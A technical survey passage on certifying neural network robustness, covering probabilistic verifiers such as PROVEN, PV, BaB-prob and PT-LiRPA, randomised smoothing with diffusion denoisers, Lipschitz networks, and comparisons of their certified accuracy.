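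McDiarmid's inequality helps more if each input has its own limit. Suppose that moving input i by up to r can change the margin by at most rKᵢ in either direction. The worst-case deduction is then r(K₁ + … + Kₙ), while the inequality deducts only r√(2 ln(1/ε))·√(K₁² + … + Kₙ²) from the average margin. For 784 equal limits and ε = 0.0001, the second deduction is 6.5 times smaller than the first, the same reduction that PROVEN gets. Because it starts from the true average margin rather than the centre of an affine bound, it avoids the slack that makes PROVEN's bound loose. However, the method still requires proven limits Kᵢ, and loose limits would make this bound loose too.

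The paper's theorem for margins has a similar weakness. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the margin's total change as a single bounded quantity. If the noise can change the margin by at most c, then at ε = 0.1 the theorem requires a clean margin of at least 2.15c minus the average change. The average change is at most c, so the clean margin must be at least 1.15c, which is already large enough that no noise in the set could change the label. The Bernstein version requires an even larger clean margin.

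Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance and can certify decisions that a worst-case bound cannot. For an error rate of ε, it requires the average noisy margin to be at least √(1/ε) standard deviations above zero, which is 3.2 at ε = 0.1 but 32 at ε = 0.001. It is therefore practical only for fairly large error rates.

The experiments used three models with seven or eight billion parameters, on tasks where the first word of the answer determines the class. With random layout changes and ε = 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality certified 8% to 9% of examples on average, and Hoeffding's inequality certified 0% to 4%. Subtracting a learned estimate of the average shift from the model's scores raised the proportion certified with Chebyshev's inequality to between 17% and 56%, depending on the model, but lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts by 3% to 5%. The models kept almost all their accuracy on certified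 examples under random changes, well above the guaranteed 90%, so the certificates are conservative.

The experiments drew 200 random variants of each prompt. If the variants are independent, 29 correct answers in a row are enough to certify ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence, without any estimate of the variance. Concentration bounds are more useful when running the model many times on each prompt is impractical and the user already knows how much the margin varies.

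## Refining affine bounds for probabilistic guarantees

PROVEN applies the noise distribution to one affine bound over the whole perturbation set, so its certificates keep most of that bound's slack. Several later methods still use affine bounds but reduce the slack, either by splitting the problem into pieces on which the bound is tighter or by narrowing the ranges over which each neuron's linear bounds must hold.

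An earlier approach propagates the whole distribution through the network instead of using affine bounds. In 2023, Pilipovsky and colleagues computed the distribution of a ReLU network's output with characteristic functions, which multiply when independent variables are added. Wang and Tsiotras note that this method is impractical for deep and wide networks and assumes the neurons in each layer are independent. That assumption can greatly change the result. In the running example, m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), both ReLUs depend on the same x, and the margin never falls below 1. If each ReLU had its own independent input, uniform between −3 and 3, the margin would be zero or less with probability 1/6.

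### Splitting the input space

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, divide the inputs into boxes. Their verifier, PV, computes a lower and an upper bound on the margin in each box. A box is safe if the lower bound is positive and unsafe if the upper bound is negative. Otherwise, PV splits the box again. The total probability of the safe boxes is a guaranteed lower bound on P(m(X) > 0), and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is a guaranteed upper bound.

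In the running example at r = 4, CROWN's bound falls to −2, so PV cannot count the interval as safe. Splitting the interval at x = 0 fixes this, as it did in the worst-case search. On the right half, the margin is exactly 2. On the left half, the input to ReLU(x+1) now ranges from −3 to 1, so CROWN uses slope 0 and proves a margin of at least 1. Both halves are therefore safe, and the proven probability is 1.

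PV averaged 21 seconds on a set of aircraft collision avoidance problems, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. It can also check statements that combine several probabilities, such as whether a disadvantaged group's approval rate is at least 80% of an advantaged group's.

Image classifiers have too many inputs for this approach. For a first-layer neuron with 784 equal weights, halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's input interval by only one part in 1,568. Narrowing the interval by 10% in every box takes 157 such halvings per box, which produces 2^157, or about 2 × 10^47, boxes.

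Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, reduce the number of boxes by choosing the cuts more carefully. Their method is for Gaussian noise and works as follows:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and draw random inputs from it.
2. If some are safe and some unsafe, favour inputs whose outputs are close to the boundary between the two.
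3. Fit a regression tree to these inputs. Its leaves are smaller boxes, whose sides tend to follow the boundary.
4. Check each new box with CROWN, and repeat until the undecided boxes have a total probability below a chosen threshold.

If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.90 and the unsafe ones 0.02, the true probability of a safe output is between 0.90 and 0.98. This range is certain even though the algorithm draws samples, because the samples only determine where to split the boxes. It also remains valid for noise outside the starting box, because only the upper bound counts that noise as safe. PROVEN's Gaussian certificates make no allowance for noise outside the box.

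Li, Chen and colleagues report speed-ups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound on benchmarks that include the five-input collision avoidance networks and a rocket landing controller. They describe PV as having exponential complexity in high dimensions. Better cuts delay this growth, but a neuron that depends equally on hundreds of pixels still needs cuts in many of them.

### Splitting on neuron inputs

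Wang and Tsiotras's BaB-prob splits on the sign of a neuron's input instead, so the number of possible splits depends on the number of neurons in the network rather than the number of pixels in the image. Each branch is a list of conditions, such as x < 0 and x + 1 ≥ 0. Within a branch, the conditioned ReLUs are linear, and the algorithm computes affine bounds on the margin and on the inputs to those ReLUs.

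The lower bound on a branch's probability is the probability that the affine bounds prove both a positive margin and every condition. The upper bound is the probability that they rule out neither a positive margin nor any of the conditions. BaB-prob adds up each kind of bound over all branches and compares the totals with the required probability. If the totals do not show whether the requirement is met, it splits the branch whose two bounds are furthest apart.

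In the running example at r = 4, the affine bound proves a probability of 0.5 before any split. Splitting on the sign of x gives two branches:

- For x ≥ 0, the lower bound on the margin is 2, which contributes the full 0.5.
- For x < 0, the lower bound is x + 2. It is positive only above −2, which contributes 0.25.

The total is now 0.75. Splitting the branch x < 0 on the sign of x + 1 makes the margin exact in both parts and raises the total to 1. This takes one more split than PV needs because a condition on one neuron does not narrow the computed range of another neuron in the same layer, so CROWN still uses slope 1 for ReLU(x+1) when x < 0.

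Splitting on x + 1 first also raises the probability to 0.75. In the worst-case search, the same split didn't help unless the other neuron's range was recomputed. The probability increases when the bound becomes positive for more inputs, even if the bound's lowest point, which determines the worst-case result, does not rise.

BaB-prob is sound because the branches cover every input exactly once and each branch's bounds are valid. It is also complete for ReLU networks, because once a branch has no unstable neurons, its affine bounds are exact and its two probabilities are equal. A network has finitely many neurons, so the search must end.

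The choice of which neuron to split matters more in deeper layers, where the affine bounds leave the sign of a neuron's input unresolved for some of the noise. Those noisy inputs count towards neither branch's lower bound, so splitting on such a neuron can leave their probability out of the total. One version of BaB-prob avoids this by first splitting neurons in the earliest unstable layer. Another scores neurons by how much a split should improve the worst-case bound, then picks the highest-scoring one whose input sign is unresolved for at most 1% of the noise.

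### BaB-prob against other verifiers

Wang and Tsiotras tested whether the margin stays positive with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian noise, allowing up to 120 seconds per case. The table shows the share of cases that each method settled. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they used 30 images per network and tested each image against one random rival class.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, earliest layer | BaB-prob, scored |
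|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| SafeNLP benchmark | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 784 | 67% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST 10×[1024] | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers | 784 | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 10×[1024] | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

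PV does best with five inputs but falls far behind with 30. On the image networks, it settles no more cases than PROVEN, which never splits. PV counts a box only if the bound is positive throughout it, while PROVEN also counts the part where the bound is positive when it is negative elsewhere. The test may slightly understate PV's performance, since PV is designed to process many boxes in parallel but processed only four at a time on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

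The comparison also included a semidefinite method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. That method confirmed none of 49 true statements about toy networks and ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network. PROVEN confirmed nine of the 49, and BaB-prob and PV confirmed all of them.

Each benchmark uses a single noise level, so these experiments do not show how BaB-prob performs as noise increases. The noise is also very small: for MNIST, 99.7% of it lies in a ball of radius 0.02. If this ball is Euclidean and pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is about 0.0007, or a sixth of one colour level. More noise makes more neurons unstable, and each may need a split. The search already runs out of time on many cases for large networks, such as the ten-layer MNIST one, so it would probably settle fewer cases at higher noise levels.

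In practice, BaB-prob's results are also uncertain, because the probability of a branch is hard to compute exactly with hundreds of inputs. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 samples and use Bernstein's inequality to bound the error in the total. Suppose the estimated total is 0.96. The chance that the true value is below 0.95 is negligible if the total comes from one branch, but the inequality only guarantees that it is at most about 0.6% if the total comes from thousands of small branches, because their errors add up.

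The reported confidence is above 0.9999 in more than 99.5% of the settled cases. However, the confidence formula is valid for a single test, while the algorithm checks its estimate after every split and stops when the estimate is favourable, which makes a false result more likely than the formula implies.

Sampling also removes much of the reason for using affine bounds here. Running the network itself on 100,000 noisy inputs is simpler, works for any network, and estimates a probability near 0.95 with a standard error of 0.0007. Wang and Tsiotras use plain sampling as the reference for their toy networks. BaB-prob offers a stronger guarantee only when the branch probabilities can be computed exactly or bounded with certainty.

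### Sampled ranges for hidden neurons

PT-LiRPA, described in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), keeps a single affine bound but tightens the linear relaxation of each neuron. It runs the network on random inputs from the perturbation set and records the lowest and highest input to each neuron. CROWN or a similar method then computes the bound as usual, with these values in place of the worst-case limits l and u.

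A narrower interval makes the triangle around a ReLU smaller and can make the neuron count as stable. In the earlier example of a first-layer neuron with 784 equal weights w, the input can move by 28·r‖w‖₂ in either direction. Even 350,000 samples of uniform noise typically move it by at most about 2.7·r‖w‖₂, so the sampled interval is about a tenth as wide. In deeper layers, the sampled ranges also avoid accumulating slack from earlier layers, because the samples pass through the real network.

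On a toy network with two inputs, whose true minimum output is −33, CROWN proves a lower bound of −42, and the sampled ranges give one of −34.4. The sampled ranges do not improve the bound in the running example, because sampling a single input recovers nearly the full range of both neurons.

The sampled limits are too narrow for the worst inputs, so the guarantee depends on what the confidence statement covers. Marzari and colleagues give two versions. In the weaker one, the affine bound is valid, with a chosen confidence, for at least a fraction R of the perturbation set. By their formula, 350,000 samples and 1,024 neurons give 99% confidence for R = 96.6% (ε = 0.034). This guarantee remains usable in larger networks, but the number of samples it needs grows slightly faster than the number of neurons.

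Plain sampling gives a much stronger guarantee from the same data. If all 350,000 sampled margins are positive, the probability of error is at most 0.000013 with 99% confidence, for a network of any size.

The stronger version is meant to cover every input in the set, including adversarial ones. It uses extreme value theory, which estimates from the lowest and highest samples how far the true extremes lie beyond them. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest samples, PT-LiRPA lowers l by

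(Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where a describes the shape of the distribution's tail. It raises u in the same way. The theorem says that a widened interval is correct with probability at least 1 − 2p, so all m neurons are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

At the experiments' setting of p = 0.01, this guarantee is vacuous for any network with more than 50 neurons, because 1 − 2mp is negative. Marzari and colleagues nevertheless describe p = 0.01 as ensuring 99% confidence in the final results for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. For 1,024 neurons, 99% confidence would require p to be about 0.000005. The correction grows roughly as 1/p, so this smaller p would make it about 2,000 times as large. At p = 0.01 the correction already averages 9% of the lowest sampled value on the two-layer MNIST network, so the corrected intervals would be far too wide to be useful.

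Marzari and colleagues say they chose settings with 1 − 2mp ≥ 0.99 for the certified radii below, but this is hard to reconcile with the large gains. The radii are averages over ten images. The last column shows how much PROVEN improved on CROWN in the PROVEN paper's experiments, which used a different sample of images.

| Network (ReLU) | CROWN | CROWN with sampled ranges | Gain | PROVEN's gain over CROWN |
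|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.0357 | 0.0558 | 56% | 76% |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.0311 | 0.0665 | 114% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 5×[2048] | 0.00241 | 0.00874 | 262% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | 0.00198 | 0.00471 | 137% | 11% |

Marzari and colleagues report radii up to 3.31 times PROVEN's, but they took PROVEN's radii from its original paper because the code was not available. Their CROWN radius for the three-layer MNIST network is 30% larger than the PROVEN paper's, so part of the difference on that network comes from the choice of images. Measured against its own baseline, PROVEN gains more on the two-layer network and much less on the deeper ones. This fits the explanation that slack in the hidden neurons' ranges limits PROVEN as depth increases.

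The sampled ranges add less than half a second in total for ten images. They also increase the radii of stronger worst-case methods, such as α-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, by at least half on the two-layer MNIST network.

The bounds can be accurate even without a valid guarantee. Marzari and colleagues compared α-CROWN with an exact solver for one perturbed image on the two-layer network. Sampled ranges tightened the bounds on all ten class scores, and the bounds still contained the exact ranges. For one class, the true minimum was 36.94, and the lower bound rose from 36.38 to 36.66. PT-LiRPA may therefore estimate the worst-case radius well. For random noise, its radii are small compared with those from plain sampling, which certified an average of 0.645 on the three-layer network at ε = 0.001.

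### Exact early layers and affine later ones

Anderson and Sojoudi's shortcut for faster sampling, described in the previous section, combines sampling with affine bounds in the opposite way. If h(x) is the output of the last layer that the shortcut runs exactly, it replaces the margin with a shallow surrogate,

g(x) = a·h(x) + d ≤ m(x).

The method draws noisy inputs and takes the smallest value of g among them. Since g never exceeds the margin m in the perturbation set, any valid lower bound on g's probabilistic robustness level is also valid for m. The number of samples stays the same, and the result holds with confidence 1 − δ.

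A network with L layers of n neurons needs about Ln² multiplications per sample. A surrogate that keeps one layer needs n multiplications for each network input, plus n for the affine function. When the network has few inputs, the surrogate can therefore reduce computation by a factor much larger than the number of layers, as in the nearly hundredfold reduction on networks with at most 25 layers.

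The surrogate loosened the bound only slightly at r = 0.1, but it should loosen it more as the noise grows, because the later layers still need limits that hold over the whole perturbation set. We can see this by adding a second layer to the running example, so that the new margin is 3 − ReLU(m(x) − 0.5). Its true minimum is 1.5 at every radius. The table compares this minimum with the bounds from CROWN and the surrogate, assuming enough samples to include a positive x.

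| Radius r | True minimum | Surrogate | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.06 | −2.5 |

The surrogate certifies a radius almost twice as large as CROWN's, but it fails just below r = 5. Running both layers exactly would certify the decision at every radius.

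## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that is easier to certify. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on all of them, and outputs the class with the most votes. The certificate gives an l2 radius within which no perturbation can change the winning class. Earlier sections treated random noise as the threat, but here the defender uses it to help certify robustness against an adversary's worst-case perturbation.

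The guarantee covers only the voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier. It does not apply to a single prediction from the base network.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest radius that can be certified from the votes alone. Suppose the base classifier assigns noisy copies of x₀ to class c with probability at least p, where p is above ½. If an attacker moves the image a distance r, the noise is centred on the moved image, and class c still wins if its probability there is above ½. We know nothing else about the base classifier, so the proof has to find the classifier that meets this condition on p and for which the probability of c falls the most.

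The further a point lies in the direction of the move, the more the move raises its probability density relative to what it was before. The worst base classifier therefore predicts c on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and another class beyond it. This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. For c to have probability p at x₀, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away. After the move it is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r away, so the probability of c is

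Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. Raising p to 0.999 increases it only to 1.55.

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input. If the margin is m(x) = w·x + b, Gaussian noise gives it a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, so p = Φ(m(x₀)/(σ‖w‖₂)). The certified radius is then m(x₀)/‖w‖₂ for every σ. The bound is exact because a linear classifier is the worst case in the proof.

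For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far too small. Cohen and colleagues give an example with one input variable and σ = 1, where the base classifier predicts class B on an interval around 0 and class A everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.61 to 0.61, less than half of the noise lands in it, wherever the noise is centred. The smoothed classifier therefore always predicts A, and no perturbation can change its prediction. At x₀ = 0, however, p is only 0.54, so the formula certifies a radius of just 0.1.

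### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence bound, p̲, on its probability. The procedure returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲) if p̲ is above ½ and abstains otherwise. They limit the chance of a false certificate, δ, to 0.001 per image.

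Even if all n samples agree, the lower confidence bound on p is only δ^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for n = 100,000 and δ = 0.001. This limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 samples, and 5σ requires 24 million.

In the running example, the base classifier's decision is the same for every input, so every vote is unanimous and the certified radius reaches the cap. With σ = 1, smoothing certifies a radius of 3.8, compared with 2 for CROWN, and increasing σ can make the certified radius arbitrarily large. This case is unusually easy because noise never changes the base classifier's decision.

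Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer samples. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. A vote over unlimited samples would still pick the right class, but with a limited number the procedure will often abstain.

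### What more noise does

The certified radius is proportional to σ for a given p, but more noise makes images harder to classify. This table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers labelled correctly with a certified l2 radius of at least the stated value. The second column gives the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples.

| σ | Cap | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
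|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

Unlike an affine bound, the certificate does not loosen as the noise grows, because smoothing relaxes no neurons and the step from p to a radius is valid and equally tight for every σ. A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. At σ = 1, the standard deviation of the noise equals the full range of a colour value, and accuracy on clean images falls to 47%.

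The base classifier also has to classify noisy images accurately, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with added noise of the same σ. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), such training makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. The usual layer-by-layer bounds on that sensitivity are too loose to prove much of the improvement.

### The l∞ norm and high dimensions

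With d inputs, the smallest l2 ball that contains an l∞ ball of radius r has radius r√d, so we divide the certified l2 radius by √d to get a certified l∞ radius. The l2 radius of 1.16 becomes 0.021 for a CIFAR-10 image, or about five colour levels. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph it becomes 0.003, which is less than one level.

Other kinds of noise can't remove this √d factor. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers a base classifier that uses only the sum of the pixel values. Independent noise changes this sum by about σ√d, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who adds r to every pixel changes it by rd, which exceeds the noise's effect once r is around σ/√d. With two classes and p = 0.99, the paper's upper limit on the certified radius for independent, symmetric noise is 7.1σ/√d, only about three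 times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies.

Uniform noise gives a much smaller certified radius. Kumar and colleagues show that if the noise on each pixel is drawn independently between −b and b, the l∞ radius is below 2b/d even when the vote is unanimous. For CIFAR-10 with b = 1, this limit is a sixth of a colour level.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to every noise distribution, including correlated noise. To certify a fixed l∞ radius for all base classifiers, the noise variance has to grow in proportion to the dimension d for 99% of the pixels, so the noise eventually hides the image. Both results concern certificates that must work for any base classifier, so a method that also used the network's weights could in principle do better.

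The l2 radius has no factor of 1/√d. Cohen and colleagues show that if an image has twice the resolution in each direction, averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the defender can double σ and certify twice the l2 radius with the same accuracy. The l∞ radius stays the same because it is the l2 radius divided by √d, which also doubles.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes an upper limit on the certified l2 radius as shrinking with 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a fraction p of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. It shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as pixels are added.

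### Diffusion denoisers

The strongest recent smoothed classifiers remove most of the noise before classifying. The theorem allows any base classifier, so it can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary image classifier, and the formula for the radius does not change. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages, as the denoiser. They picked the stage whose noise level matches σ and removed all the noise at once.

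The denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, and the error remains in the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier to tolerate this error. For each training image, the method draws random noise, adjusts it by gradient steps to make the denoised image harder to classify, and trains on the result. The table compares ImageNet results, again as percentages of images certified with the correct label.

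| Method | l2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, no denoiser (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser, pre-trained classifier | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on denoised images | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard noise (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The gains since 2019 are large, but the differences between the diffusion methods are less certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested on 100 ImageNet images, so their percentages near 50% have a standard error of about five points. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tested a similar pipeline with a pre-trained classifier on 2,048 images and certified only 51.6% of them at radius 0.5.

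On CIFAR-10, denoising helps mainly at larger radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 46.6% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 39.6% for SmoothAdv, an earlier method that trains the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed one. At radius 0.25, SmoothAdv certifies more images (74.9% compared with 69.6%).

More elaborate denoising does not always help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) finds that extra denoising steps add randomness of their own. Taking five votes for each noisy copy instead of one offsets this. It raises certified accuracy because the winning class gets a larger majority on easy images, but accuracy on clean images falls.

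### Comparison with deterministic certificates

Smoothing and affine bounds certify different classifiers, so differences in certified accuracy can reflect the classifier and its training as well as the proof. To reduce this problem, Cohen and colleagues used the same small residual network for smoothing and for Wong and Kolter's affine method. On CIFAR-10 in the l2 norm, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to Wong and Kolter's training, which pushes many of the network's weights to zero. Their comparison with CROWN is less informative because they applied CROWN to an ordinarily trained network.

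More recent affine methods still trail randomised smoothing in the l2 norm. SDP-CROWN reached 49% certified accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.094. SmoothAdv reached 74.9% at a radius more than two and a half times as large, though with a much deeper network.

In the l∞ norm, the comparison depends on the radius. Certifying 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an l2 radius of 0.43, where SmoothAdv's certified share lies between its 74.9% at 0.25 and its 63.4% at 0.5. This is about the same as the 66.0% reached by the best network from the earlier section on certified training. At 8/255 the required l2 radius is 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of images at 1.5, while the affine verifier certified 35.5% at 8/255. Newer smoothed classifiers should narrow this gap, but even Hedayatnia and colleagues certified their 46.6% at a radius of only 1.0.

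*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits an earlier paper with state-of-the-art l∞ certificates, obtained by converting l2 guarantees. The CIFAR-10 figures make this plausible only for small radii. Marzari and colleagues report that their sampled neuron ranges give l∞ radii up to 2.26 times those from smoothing, but they tested with the norm that suits smoothing least, and the doubts about their confidence level apply here too.

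The main deterministic alternative to smoothing in the l2 norm is a network with a small Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its score vector changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified l2 radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. Certification takes one run of the network and has no chance of producing a false certificate. Smoothing relies on a similar bound, since Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability under the noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, but this bound comes from the noise rather than from the network's layers.

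Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of ordinary layers gives a value of L far above the true one. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the product stays at 1 however deep the network is. They also replace convolutions with shifts of the image's features, after proving that the only single-channel convolutions that preserve length are shifts, possibly with a change of sign. This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters.

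Smoothing still certifies more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. At an l2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports 56.1% for a smoothed ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and quotes 41.2% for the larger LipNeXt. The smoothed classifier ran its network 2,000 times per image, while LipNeXt runs once. At a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues improve on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to eight percentage points.

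### Cheaper guarantees averaged over inputs

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces the computation needed for smoothing by giving up the guarantee for each image. Its proxy certificate, ProxC, adds noise to an image once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the score of the predicted class is above a threshold. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be false approvals, meaning that ProxC approves a prediction that a perturbation changes.

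To choose the threshold, the defender runs the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that fail it can lead to a false approval, so the defender picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves them. The limit on this approval rate must be below 5%, because an attacker can raise the rate by moving the image. The smoothing formula gives the limit as Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which for σ = 0.5 is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.4% at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, which 500 images are too few to establish, and the basic method certifies nothing there. A variant that takes up to 20,000 noisy samples of each calibration image certifies 38.9% of predictions at this radius with a diffusion denoiser.

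The table shows ImageNet results for a ResNet-50. The share approved includes predictions that are stable but wrong.

| l2 radius | Approved, smoothing | Approved, ProxC | Approved and correct, smoothing | Approved and correct, ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 47.6% | 28.0% |

The approval takes one run of the network instead of 1,950. The defender still chooses the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. A variant uses even fewer runs by taking both the label and the approval from a single noisy copy, but its guarantee applies to a randomised prediction.

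The 5% limit is a percentage of all inputs, not of approved ones, so at r = 0.5, where ProxC approves 29% of predictions, the guarantee alone would allow about one approval in six to be false. Measured false approvals were much rarer, at 0.26% of all inputs. The risk can also exceed 5% for a particular class or a particular set of calibration images. The guarantee allows an attacker to perturb each image, but it fails if future images come from a different distribution or if the attacker chooses which images arrive.

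The defender can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At r = 0.14, this approves 72.4% of predictions, slightly more than smoothing alone does, and takes 829 runs per image on average. Predictions that the proxy approves still have only the averaged guarantee.
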